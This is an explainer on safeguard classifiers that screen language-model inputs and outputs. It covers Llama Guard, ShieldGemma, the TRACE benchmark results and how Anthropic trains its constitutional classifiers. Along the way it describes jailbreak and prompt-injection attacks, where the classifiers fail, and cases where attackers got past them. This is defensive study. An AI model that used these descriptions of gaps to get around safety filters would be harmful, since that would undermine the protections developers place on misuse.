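# Safeguard classifiers that enforce AI usage policies

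## What a safeguard classifier is and what it enforces

A safeguard classifier is a machine-learning model that works beside a larger language model, called the guarded model, which writes the answers. The classifier scores the text going into or coming out of the guarded model for how likely it is to break the developer's usage policy, the written rules on what people may and may not do with the model. If the score is above a set threshold, the system acts, most often by stopping the answer. These classifiers grew out of the tools that websites use to moderate posts, and hate speech, sexual content and self-harm are still standard categories. Since 2025, developers have also used them against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. Six current Claude models have such classifiers, according to *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for programmers from Claude's developer, Anthropic.

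To train a safeguard classifier, developers have to turn a written policy into labelled examples. According to *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), Meta's paper on an openly released safeguard classifier, this requires a taxonomy of risks, which become the classes the model can assign, and guidelines that set the line between allowed and disallowed content within each class. People label examples using those guidelines, and the classifier trains on the results. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that under this usual method the classifier is not given the policy text and has to infer the rules from what the labelled examples have in common. It therefore enforces an estimate of the policy, which is unreliable wherever examples near the line are scarce.

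A safeguard classifier can enforce any rule for which a developer can supply examples, including rules that don't concern danger to the public. Anthropic sorts its refusals into cyber harm, biological harm, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, help with building competing AI models, and a general category for other harms. The ban on helping competitors comes from the company's commercial terms.

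### One request, from prompt to answer

A computer security student might ask a chatbot how a well-known piece of malware spread. Her request is harmless, but it uses the same vocabulary as some harmful requests.

The prompt first goes to an input classifier, which scores only what the user has sent. If the score is too high, the exchange ends before the guarded model writes anything. On Anthropic's platform, the student's app then receives a normal response that contains no text but gives a stop reason of "refusal" and the name of the policy area, in this case "cyber". AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which also sells access to Claude, shows its customers a sample notice for such a case, stating that the request "was blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy". Other services return an error instead, such as Azure OpenAI, the cloud service covered by Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*.

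If the prompt passes, the guarded model starts producing its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most chat apps show the tokens as they arrive. An output classifier checks the answer as it grows. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one that estimates after every token how likely the finished answer is to be harmful. Once the estimate passes the threshold, the system stops the stream. The student may already have part of an answer on her screen, and Anthropic tells app developers to discard this partial answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the prompt.

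When a check fires, a system has options besides stopping the response. It can hand the request to a less capable model, which is called fallback, or let the guarded model answer under closer instructions. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes adding a few lines to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, to steer the reply when a user seems to want spam or malware. The check may also be a first screen that uses little compute and can only pass the case to a classifier that uses more. In one such cascade, Cunningham and colleagues sent about a tenth of all traffic to the second stage, which would be an intolerable share to refuse.

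Enforcement depends on the ordinary software around the classifier. In tests that Sharma and colleagues ran, the output classifier flagged one attacker's material, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through to the user, so the attacker appeared to have beaten the system outright. Microsoft puts availability ahead of enforcement by design. If its filter is down or too slow, the request still completes, unfiltered, with an error note in the response that the app's developer has to look for.

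### Refusal training, keyword lists and account review

In refusal training, the developer trains the guarded model itself to decline certain requests, and its refusals are ordinary written answers. A safeguard classifier is separate from the model and can cut off an answer that the model would otherwise have finished.

To measure how much each part contributes, Sharma and colleagues took a random tenth of the prompts that invited attackers had sent to their system and ran them against several versions of it. A model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them, and refusal training reduced that only to about 14%. Adding an input classifier cut the figure to 2%, and input and output classifiers together cut it to 0.5%. The 16% figure is low, probably because many attackers had changed the meaning of their questions to get them through. A sample of attacks is also weak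 evidence about undisguised requests, where refusal training presumably helps most.

A second test used machine-generated jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's own summary of the work, reports that the share that succeeded fell from 86% with refusal training alone to 4.4% with classifiers added. The researchers had first removed every attack that failed even on a model without safety training, so the 86% applies only to attacks that already worked on such a model.

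Refusal training has improved since then. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the Astra model refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 14%, because the attacks, the subject and the company all differ. But it makes it risky to assume that the first layer, trained refusals, is still as weak as it was in early 2025. OpenAI still kept its classifiers, as a layer between the trained refusals and its offline detection.

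Keyword filters are older and much simpler than classifiers. A blocklist matches strings of characters regardless of context. Anthropic illustrates its own rules with the example that recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not. A blocklist containing "mustard" would block both, while one containing only "mustard gas" would block a pupil writing about the First World War and miss any request that avoids the phrase. A classifier can learn from examples to tell these requests apart, though it will get some of them wrong. Developers still use exact matching where they want exact matches. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists blocklists and hash-matching alongside classifiers, and Anthropic compares hashes (a kind of digital fingerprint) of uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material.

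Account review happens later and covers more activity. A classifier in the request path has a fraction of a second to assess what is usually a single conversation, while reviewers can examine weeks of activity. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries to find conduct that looks wrong only in aggregate, such as an automated influence campaign. People often make the decision at this stage. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that trained staff assess flagged accounts and conversations in context. The penalty is also heavier, since a user can lose the account. Anthropic's *Platform Security* reports 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024, about 36,000 appeals and about 1,500 reversals. Roughly 4% of appeals succeeded, but that rate is a poor guide to how many bans were mistaken, because most banned users never appealed.

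In practice, the layers influence one another. OpenAI has the model refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it assesses as higher risk, so earlier findings from human review or automated monitoring can change the answer a user gets later.

### Counting the errors

The table shows the two ways a classifier can be right and the two ways it can be wrong, using invented counts for 1,000 requests, 100 of which break the policy.

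| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the policy | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Harmless | 18 (false positives) | 882 (true negatives) | 900 |

Recall, which some papers call the true-positive rate, is the share of policy-breaking requests that the classifier catches, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged requests that actually break policy, 90 of 108, or about 83%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the classifier flags, 18 of 900, or 2%. Precision and the false-positive rate both reflect the same 18 mistakes, but precision measures them against the 108 flagged requests and the false-positive rate against the 900 harmless ones, so confusing the two can make a system look far better or worse than it is. The flag rate is the share of all requests that the classifier flags, 108 of 1,000, or 10.8%.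 Developers often quote it for live traffic because they can calculate it from the logs without deciding which requests were truly harmful.

A false refusal occurs when a false positive leads the system to block or downgrade a harmless request. The student with her malware question would be one of the 18. Anthropic warns that harmless work can trigger its cyber, biological and general categories, and its billing rules suggest where these mistakes are more common. Anthropic charges for requests refused before any output under biology, competing models or reasoning extraction, the categories in which it measured few false positives as of September 2026, but not for those refused under cyber or general harms.

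The threshold is the score above which the system acts, and moving it reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose the developer lowers it in the example, so that the classifier now catches 97 of the 100 bad requests but also flags 72 harmless ones. Recall rises to 97%, the false-positive rate rises from 2% to 8%, and precision drops to 57%. Choosing a threshold is therefore a judgment about how many harmless requests to flag for each additional attack caught. Sharma and colleagues set limits on false positives for ordinary and borderline prompts, then searched for the pair of input and output thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. Microsoft uses a coarser scale, rating content as safe, low, medium or high in severity and filtering it from a configured level upward.

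Developers learn about false positives from user complaints, but false negatives stay hidden unless someone looks for them. Red-teaming means having people attack a system on the developer's behalf to find out what gets through before a real attacker does. A bug bounty opens that work to outsiders and pays them by results. Sharma and colleagues, for example, offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten of their test questions.

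Recall measured on past attacks soon goes out of date. Harmless requests will look much the same next month, but attackers study what failed and change it, so a classifier that caught 90% of last year's attacks may catch far fewer of the next ones.

### Why add a second model

One reason to use a separate classifier is that it is easier to maintain. A developer who learns of a new jailbreak could retrain the guarded model against it, but that model also writes code, translates and does many other tasks, all of which would need testing again. A classifier has only one task to retest. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a deployed classifier that is updated in rounds. Each round starts from the same base model and trains it on the examples kept from every earlier round. The operators then test the new version on the latest scenario and the older ones, using F1, a single score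 that combines precision and recall (0.87 in the table above). If the new version does badly, they discard it and keep the previous one, so none of the failed training carries over.

Keeping the parts separate also lets a developer change the rules after launch. OpenAI often starts a new model under stricter policies, then adjusts them as it learns what risks arise in use. The internal classifier that enforces these policies takes the policy text as an input, so OpenAI can change them faster than it could retrain even a classifier.

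Adding a separate classifier also means that one prompt has to defeat two models. A jailbreak is written to manipulate the guarded model, but an output classifier reads only that model's answer, and forbidden instructions in plain words look much the same whichever prompt produced them. Sharma and colleagues compare this kind of layered defense to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice covers most of the holes in the one before. However, the two models may well share blind spots, because for the first round of tests the researchers made the classifiers by fine-tuning Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model that the classifiers guarded. Attackers also learn to write prompts that get past both models at once. In Anthropic's seven-day public trial in February 2025, four participants got past every level of a system guarded by classifiers, all of them in the last two days.

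### Misuse, accident and the question of kind

Writers on AI risk commonly separate misuse, in which a person uses a system to cause harm, from accidents, in which a system behaves in ways that nobody intended. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) found that division already prevailing and added a structural view, which asks how a technology changes the incentives and surroundings of the people who build and use it. Misuse is usually addressed by controlling who may do what, and accidents by making systems robust and easier to inspect. A safeguard classifier exists to stop misuse, but its makers build it with the methods of accident prevention. They use test sets, error rates, and thresholds, and they retrain the classifier when something slips through. It can therefore be judged either as access control that uses machine learning or as reliability engineering. Under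 the access control view, the classifier denied the student permission for something she was entitled to do when it blocked her malware question, whereas under the reliability view she encountered a defect that occurs at a known rate.

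## Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and other open moderation classifiers

Outsiders can test a company's unpublished safeguard classifier only by sending requests through its product. When a developer publishes a classifier's weights (the numbers it learned in training), anyone can run it on labelled examples and count the errors. Meta published the weights for Llama Guard in December 2023.

At the time, the obvious way to filter a chatbot was to reuse an existing moderation tool, such as Google's Perspective API or OpenAI's moderation service. Inan and colleagues objected that each tool enforced one fixed policy and that customers couldn't retrain it. The tools also didn't distinguish a user's request from a chatbot's answer. A policy may need to treat the two differently because users mostly ask for information and chatbots mostly supply it.

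### How Llama Guard reaches a verdict

Llama Guard is a 7-billion-parameter language model that Meta fine-tuned from Llama 2 for classification alone. Its prompt contains, in order, an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the chatbot's, a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions of what each one forbids and allows, the conversation, and the required output format.

Meta's sample policy had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, regulated substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. The category descriptions clarify cases that are unclear from the names alone. For example, if a user expresses an intent to self-harm, even a kind and supportive answer counts as unsafe unless it points to health resources. Criminal planning covers only crimes that fit none of the other categories.

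Llama Guard can check both user prompts and chatbot answers, because only the wording of its instruction changes. In one of Meta's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from the zoo. The prompt is safe, but the answer violates the criminal planning category. When Llama Guard assesses an answer, its input also includes the question, which makes it an exchange classifier.

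Llama Guard's output begins with "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" a second line lists the categories that the text violates. Each of these two words is a single token for Llama Guard. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the probability of "unsafe" as the first token can serve as the classifier's score.

For training data, Meta took the opening prompts from a public Anthropic dataset on harmlessness and had an internal Llama model write answers to them, some compliant and some refusing. Meta's own red team then labelled every prompt and answer. Meta used three-quarters of the resulting 13,997 labelled pairs for training. Just over half of the prompts were safe. The unsafe ones were spread very unevenly across categories, with 3,915 under criminal planning, 166 under guns and illegal weapons, and 89 under suicide and self-harm.

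On Meta's own test prompts, Llama Guard scored 0.945, compared with 0.764 for OpenAI's service and 0.728 for Google's Perspective. These scores are areas under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which average precision over all levels of recall and so don't depend on any one threshold. A perfect classifier scores 1. The comparison favours Llama Guard because OpenAI and Google built their tools for different policies. On a test set that OpenAI labelled under its own policy, OpenAI's service scored slightly higher, at 0.856 to Llama Guard's 0.847.

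### A policy in the prompt and a policy in the weights

A conventional classifier encodes its policy only in its weights, so a developer who wants to permit discussion of cannabis has to relabel examples and retrain the model. With Llama Guard, the developer can instead delete the regulated substances category from the prompt or rewrite its description.

Meta trained Llama Guard so that editing the list of harm categories would affect its verdicts. In some training examples, Meta removed random categories that the text didn't violate. In others, it removed every category that the text did violate and changed the label to "safe", so that the correct answer depended on the policy as well as the text. Meta also shuffled the category numbers to keep the model from memorising which number went with which harm.

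To measure the effect of changing the policy without retraining, Inan and colleagues ran Llama Guard on OpenAI's test set with three different prompts.

| Classifier and policy in the prompt | AUPRC on OpenAI's test set |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard, Meta's categories | 0.837 |
| Llama Guard, OpenAI's categories with short descriptions | 0.847 |
| Llama Guard, the same plus 2 to 4 examples per category | 0.872 |
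| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.856 |

With a few examples in the prompt, Llama Guard beat OpenAI's moderation service on OpenAI's own data. But replacing Meta's categories with OpenAI's raised its score only from 0.837 to 0.847. The two companies' policies overlap heavily, and the test checks only whether a prompt breaks any rule, so a classifier could do well while largely ignoring the categories it was given.

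Meta's category-by-category results are better evidence that the list matters. In those tests, the prompt names a single category and violations of all the others count as harmless, so if only weapons are listed, the model should label a burglary plan "safe". Llama Guard's scores for assessing prompts this way ranged from 0.69 for sexual content to 0.94 for regulated substances. But it had trained on these categories, and its scores fell on OpenAI's, partly because OpenAI separates hate from hate that calls for violence, a distinction Meta's taxonomy lacks. Editing the prompt can evidently switch off a category the model has learned, but there is much less evidence that it can teach the model a distinction absent from its training data.

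When a prompt isn't enough, developers can still retrain Llama Guard, and its earlier training reduces the amount of new data they need. Inan and colleagues fine-tuned both Llama Guard and plain Llama 2 on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations between users and chatbots. Llama Guard needed only 20% of the training data to match Llama 2 trained on all of it.

### ShieldGemma's synthetic data and its score

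Google released its open classifier, ShieldGemma, in July 2024 in three sizes, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, all fine-tuned from its Gemma 2 models (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The small version suits live filtering, where delay and cost matter, and the larger ones suit jobs such as grading another model's output. The taxonomy has six harm types: sexually explicit content, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, violence, and obscenity. Google trained the models on all six but reported results only for the first four, the types it had set out to generate data for.

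Real chat logs contain few harmful requests and raise privacy problems, so Google produced most of its training data with language models:

1. Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, listed harmful topics and kinds of text in which they might come up, such as an email or a tweet.
2. A language model wrote prompts for combinations of topic, harm type, kind of text and place, and another wrote answers to go with some of them. This gave 100,000 examples.
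3. Further models criticised batches of these and wrote 20,000 harder or more varied ones. Google added 14,000 examples from Anthropic's public data.
4. An algorithm selected 15,000 examples for labelling. It favoured those that an earlier Gemma model scored close to 0.5, and spread its choices across clusters of similar texts.
5. Three people rated each example, and the majority decided the label.

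The human ratings were necessary because a model prompted to write a harmful request doesn't always produce one. For example, combining chefs, stereotypes and hate speech produced a request for a report on how hot-headed head chefs are. Google used 10,500 of the 15,000 labelled examples for training. It then made extra copies in which it swapped identity terms, such as one nationality for another, and kept the original labels. This was meant to stop the classifier's verdict from depending on which group a text mentioned, although Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that discrepancies remain.

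Each ShieldGemma prompt contains one rule, for example against hate speech, and asks whether the text violates it. The model's answer starts with "Yes" or "No". To check a text against several rules, the developer runs the model once for each, and Google took the highest result as the overall score. The score for a single rule is

$$p = \frac{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T} + \alpha}{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T} + e^{LL(\text{No})/T} + 2\alpha}$$

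where LL is the log likelihood of a token, meaning the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it. T (the temperature) and α are settings that the developer chooses. Google's published results use T = 1 and α = 0, which reduces the formula to the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60, "No" 0.20, and other tokens the remaining 0.20. The log likelihoods of "Yes" and "No" are about −0.51 and −1.61, and the score is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. With a threshold of 0.7, the system flags the text. Raising the temperature T from 1 to 2 replaces the two probabilities with their square roots, 0.775 and 0.447, and the score drops to 0.63, so the same text passes. When α is 0, changing T moves scores towards or away from 0.5 without changing their order, so a developer can restore the old behaviour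 by adjusting the threshold.

The constant α matters most when the model gives little probability to either word. Probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01 also produce a score of 0.75 when α is 0. Raising α to 0.1 lowers that score to 0.54, but lowers the score in the first example only to 0.70.

On OpenAI's test set and ToxicChat, the 9-billion-parameter version of ShieldGemma averaged 10.8 points more AUPRC than the original Llama Guard, a model of similar size that Meta had trained on about as many examples. Most of the gain came from ToxicChat, where ShieldGemma scored 0.782 and Llama Guard 0.626. The largest ShieldGemma averaged less than two points above the smallest. Zeng and colleagues warn that their models may interpret the rules too strictly, and they advise developers to adjust the threshold to their own use.

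### The models that replaced them

Meta has since released Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, built on newer Llama models, along with Llama Guard 3 Vision, which also accepts images. Google's *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) moderates images, so it is more an extension of the original than a replacement.

Other companies have extended the idea of putting the policy in the prompt. NVIDIA's NemotronGuard accepts categories that the developer defines. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a developer's written policy as input each time it runs, as does the classifier that OpenAI uses internally. Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, instead adds a third output, "controversial", between safe and unsafe, so each developer can decide whether to block borderline content.

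In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 open classifiers, none of them their own. Their benchmark contains 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese. The harmless prompts come from real conversations, and the harmful ones cover nine kinds of risk and ten ways of attacking a model. Four reasoning models responded to the prompts, producing reasoning traces (the text a model writes before it answers) and final answers. The table gives F1 scores in per cent for ten of the classifiers.

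| Classifier (billions of parameters) | Prompts | Reasoning traces | Final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 (7) | 39.9 | 24.3 | 34.7 |
| Llama Guard 2 (8) | 70.5 | 63.7 | 63.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8) | 73.1 | 63.1 | 66.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12) | 66.5 | 50.7 | 62.9 |
| ShieldGemma (9) | 60.5 | 59.0 | 57.9 |
| NemotronGuard (8) | 86.0 | 77.7 | 80.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20) | 87.0 | 79.6 | 81.4 |
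| Qwen3Guard (8) | 88.4 | 75.7 | 83.6 |
| PolyGuard (8) | 91.2 | 82.6 | 84.2 |
| YuFeng-XGuard (8) | 88.3 | 84.3 | 86.1 |

About 57% of the prompts are unsafe, so a classifier that flagged every prompt would have 100% recall, 57% precision and an F1 of about 73%. Llama Guard 3 scored roughly the same, and Meta's and Google's other models scored lower, including Llama Guard 3's successor, Llama Guard 4. A score below 73% is poor, but it doesn't make a classifier worse than one that blocks everything, because F1 doesn't count the harmless prompts a classifier correctly allows.

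Among the older models, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 2 flagged far too much harmless content, while Llama Guard 1, the larger Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4 mostly erred by missing harmful content. gpt-oss-safeguard also leaned towards misses. If a classifier provides a score, developers can correct some of this imbalance by adjusting its threshold.

The ranking of the top classifiers deserves some caution. The harmful prompts come from an earlier benchmark, S-Eval, which shares several authors with YuFeng-XGuard. Most of the labels come from a vote among three large language models, one of which belongs to the same Qwen family as Qwen3Guard. Either connection could raise a classifier's score by a few points, but is unlikely to explain the gap of 15 or more points between the newer classifiers and Llama Guard 3 on final answers. The labels are only "safe" or "unsafe", so the benchmark can't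 show whether Qwen3Guard's middle grade is useful.

Detecting that a prompt is unsafe was much easier than identifying why. PolyGuard had the best F1 on prompts but scored only 16.6% on naming the category of risk. gpt-oss-safeguard scored highest among the models that name a category, at 62.3%. Some of the errors may come from a mismatch between a classifier's own categories and the benchmark's. Developers need the correct category if they want to tell users which rule they broke or apply different penalties to different violations.

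Even the strongest classifiers failed against one type of attack that disguises the text of a request. YuFeng-XGuard's F1 dropped to 35% and PolyGuard's to 30% on final answers produced under this attack.

### How far a general harm taxonomy transfers

A classifier trained on one chat dataset does fairly well on others that cover similar harms, but clearly worse than one trained on them. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) compares three copies of the researchers' own classifier, each trained on a different dataset. On prompts from WildGuardMix, the copy trained on that dataset reached an F1 of 88.9%, compared with 82.9% for the copy trained on AEGIS2.0 and 73.8% for the one trained on ToxicChat. On ToxicChat, the copy trained on it scored 83.7% and the other two about 70%. Only the training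 data differed between the copies, and it made a difference of up to 15 points. Because the copies share a design, the researchers' interest in showing that it beats its rivals is less of a concern here.

Moderation classifiers are harder to transfer to agents that use tools to send email, move money or edit files. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 on 60 curated tool calls. It flagged 85% of the violations and wrongly blocked 9% of the permitted calls. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which attackers try to slip their own instructions to an agent, it flagged 54% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 10% of the legitimate tasks.

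Both sets concern agents, but they give the classifier different amounts of context. The curated set contains complete tool calls. From AgentDojo, Ray took only the text of 97 user tasks and 35 attacker goals, without the history around them. An instruction to pay a bill reads the same whether the account holder typed it or a stranger hid it in an email. General-purpose models also struggled with this material. When Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) was set to miss only 1% of the attacks, it blocked 78% of the legitimate tasks. The sample is also small. The 54% figure represents 19 of 35 attacks, so each attack counts for almost three percentage points.

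In another experiment, Ray built 123 pairs in which the action and the instruction were identical, but the instruction came from the user in one version and from untrusted material returned by a tool in the other. A classifier that reads only the action can do no better than chance on these pairs. When Ray included the source, a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised version a higher risk score in 116 of the 123 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 15 and gave equal scores in the rest. A list of harmful kinds of content has no category for actions the user didn't request, and adding one would help only if the classifier also received the source of the instruction and was capable enough to use it.

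With robots, the harm often depends on the physical surroundings. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several safeguards on an agent that carries out household tasks in a simulator. They gave it 300 safe instructions and 300 unsafe ones, and used five kinds of jailbreak with the unsafe ones. Without a safeguard, the agent caused the intended harm in 47.7% of the attacks. The table shows the results for Llama Guard 3 Vision, which checked either the instruction or the agent's plan, with and without an image of the room.

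| What Llama Guard 3 Vision checked | Attacks let through | Harm carried out | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction, text only | 40.0% | 20.1% | 2.7% |
| Instruction with image | 54.5% | 28.6% | 1.7% |
| Plan, text only | 44.4% | 21.2% | 21.7% |
| Plan with image | 66.1% | 34.1% | 11.7% |

A general classifier cut the rate of harm by more than half when it checked the text of the instruction, and it blocked few safe tasks. However, its results varied widely between attacks. In that same configuration, it let through about 15% of the attempts under one jailbreak and 67% under another, which reworded dangerous requests to sound harmless. Adding the image made detection worse, though it should have helped with such requests by showing, for example, what is next to the stove. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary household objects fill most of the picture and dilute the warning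 signs in the text, but they haven't tested this explanation.

Specialised training brought only a modest improvement. EMBGuard, a classifier built for hazards around embodied agents, let through 33% of attacks when it checked the text of instructions, compared with 40% for Llama Guard. When it checked plans, it let through 38% of attacks, compared with 44% for Llama Guard, but blocked 31% of safe tasks, compared with 22%. RoboSafe, a system that checks every action against the state of the simulated room, let through 7% of attacks but blocked 91% of safe tasks, which makes it almost useless as a safeguard for household robots in its present form.

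None of these results measures how well an open classifier can separate legitimate biology questions from dangerous ones. Llama Guard's original policy put biological and chemical weapons in the same category as guns and explosives, and Meta's data contained only 166 prompts for that category. A classifier needs many more examples of both legitimate and dangerous biology questions to tell them apart. Anthropic later generated such examples from a constitution, a written list of permitted and restricted content.

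## How constitutional classifiers are trained, and how the first ones performed

Anthropic published its method for producing such examples in January 2025. The method was meant to stop universal jailbreaks, single attack strategies that get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a subject. Anthropic reasoned that a person without scientific training who wants to build a weapon needs help at many steps, can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, and needs specific instructions rather than general knowledge. A trick that works on one question in ten would do little for that person, but a universal jailbreak would in effect give them a model without safeguards.

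### The constitution

Anthropic's constitution for chemical weapons is in plain English. Its restricted part is short and covers acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering the chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most tightly, and getting around the checks on who can obtain them.

The permitted part is far longer. Much of it is ordinary chemistry, from batteries and food preservation to school laboratory work, and it also allows very basic or vague information about chemical weapons. The rest is unrelated to chemistry and includes harmless topics, such as gardening advice, as well as harmful ones, such as phishing scams and homemade guns. A classifier trained on this list should let a request for a phishing email through, because the guarded model's refusal training or a different classifier is meant to catch it.

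Several permitted entries share their wording with restricted ones. Purifying natural gas is permitted, for example, but purifying a restricted chemical is not. Scaling up production is permitted for farming but restricted for certain chemicals. Because the data includes these near-matches, the classifier can't predict the label from the verb alone and has to use the rest of the sentence.

### From categories to training data

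Anthropic writes the examples with a "helpful-only" model, trained to comply with any request, because an ordinary chat model would refuse much of the work. The model writes questions that span the constitution's categories, along with harmful and harmless answers to each. It still refuses sometimes, so another language model looks for refusals and removes them. A refusal left in the data under a harmful label would teach the classifier to flag refusals.

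Google used human raters to check ShieldGemma's generated examples, but Anthropic's pipeline filters its examples with language models. Anthropic can therefore quickly add a category, generate new examples and retrain without collecting anything by hand. But if the generating model's examples put a category's boundary in the wrong place, the classifier will probably learn the same mistake.

The next step is augmentation, which creates more examples by changing the form of existing ones. Language models translate them, paraphrase them, attach different system prompts, recast them in the style of known jailbreaks, and combine several of these changes. The meaning stays the same, so the label does too. In Anthropic's tests, classifiers trained with more transformations generally caught more attacks. Larger classifiers and larger training sets also helped.

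Automated red-teaming adds attacks that the fixed transformations wouldn't produce. A language model receives descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and forbidden questions from the synthetic data, then writes new attacks, some long or spread over several turns. At first, training on these attacks made the classifiers refuse too much, because many of the attacks added noise by drawing harmful output from the target model that didn't answer the original question. So Anthropic kept only the attacks that produced answers with enough overlap with a helpful-only model's answer to the original question. It balanced them with a similar number of harmless questions about dangerous subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons.

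The attacks and the harmless questions together made up less than 2% of the training examples, and the method works without them. Anthropic used them in the classifiers for its bounty programme but left them out of the later chemical weapons version, because some of the supposedly harmless questions came too close to the restricted categories.

The last part of the training data is a fixed pool of harmless prompts and answers that doesn't come from the constitution. Outside contractors supplied it, and Anthropic says it used no customer conversations for this purpose.

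### Why the permitted categories matter

To measure what the permitted categories contribute, Anthropic trained classifiers without the data generated from them, but kept the fixed pool of harmless material. Classifiers trained with the permitted data were over 40% better at catching attacks at the same limit on false positives.

Training on harmless examples helps a classifier catch harmful ones because it lets the developer set a lower threshold for flagging prompts. Suppose a developer will accept flags on one harmless prompt in a hundred. A classifier trained on dangerous chemistry but little ordinary chemistry might give students' homework questions a score of 0.8. To stay within the limit, the developer has to set the threshold above 0.8, and a disguised attack that scores 0.7 gets through. If training on permitted chemistry lowers the homework score to 0.3, the developer can lower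 the threshold to 0.5, and the system stops the same attack.

Leaving out any one group of permitted categories also made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier. Even examples about gardening or phishing therefore help, perhaps because they show how narrow the restricted subject is. In preliminary experiments, the researchers also reduced false positives by finding harmless subjects that one version refused too often, adding them to the permitted list, and training the next version on the enlarged list.

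### Scoring an answer before it is finished

The input classifier works much like Llama Guard, giving its verdict as the next word it predicts. It also flags any attempt to set up a cipher or private code with the model, whatever its purpose, because an output classifier might not be able to read the coded answer.

The output classifier has to assess the response at every token, so Anthropic added a small layer, called a value head, that converts the classifier's internal state at each token into a score. In tests, both the input and output classifiers were more accurate when they answered by predicting a word, but Anthropic accepted some loss of accuracy in the output classifier because the value head made streaming simpler.

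Both classifiers learned better when training started from a base model, which has only been trained to predict text, than from a chat model. A chat model's refusal training may have taught it, for example, to treat every discussion of explosives as harmful, which makes it harder to learn a narrower rule about chemical weapons.

The training labels apply to whole answers. For an answer with tokens $t_1$ to $t_T$, the label $y$ is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The output classifier has to estimate $y$ from the first token, then from the first two, and so on to the end. Training reduces the following loss:

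$$\mathcal{L}(y, t_{1:T}) = \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}(y, p_{T'})$$

Here $p_{T'}$ is the estimated probability, after $T'$ tokens, that the whole answer will be harmful. The second term adds up the binary cross-entropy at every token,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}(y, p) = -y \ln p - (1-y)\ln(1-p)$$

which is close to zero when the estimate agrees with the label and grows steeply when the classifier is confident and wrong. The first term is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token of a text. It acts as a brake that keeps the classifier from losing what it knows about language, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

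The value $p_{T'}$ can be either the score at the current token or the highest score so far, called the running maximum. The table compares the two on an invented five-token answer and gives the summed cross-entropy for each possible label.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 | Loss if the answer is harmless | Loss if it is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current score | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.96 | 7.93 |
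| Running maximum | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 7.24 | 4.23 |
| Equal mix of the two | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 4.12 | 5.31 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the system stops this answer at the third token. The low scores at the fourth and fifth make no difference, because the user never receives those tokens and the system can't reverse its decision. Training reflects this by using the running maximum, which carries the third token's high score forward to the fourth and fifth. If the answer was harmless, the mistake at the third token therefore counts three times, and the loss rises from 2.96 to 7.24. If the answer was harmful, one high score was enough to stop it, so the low scores that follow add almost nothing to the loss.

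The running maximum has a drawback early in training. Only the highest-scoring token affects it, so the other tokens provide no signal to learn from and training can become unstable. Anthropic therefore starts with the current score and shifts gradually:

$$p_{T'} = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_{T'}) + \omega \max_{\tau \le T'} \sigma(z_\tau)$$

where $z$ is the value head's raw output and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which converts it to a number between 0 and 1. The weight $\omega$ starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training. The last row of the table corresponds to $\omega = 0.5$.

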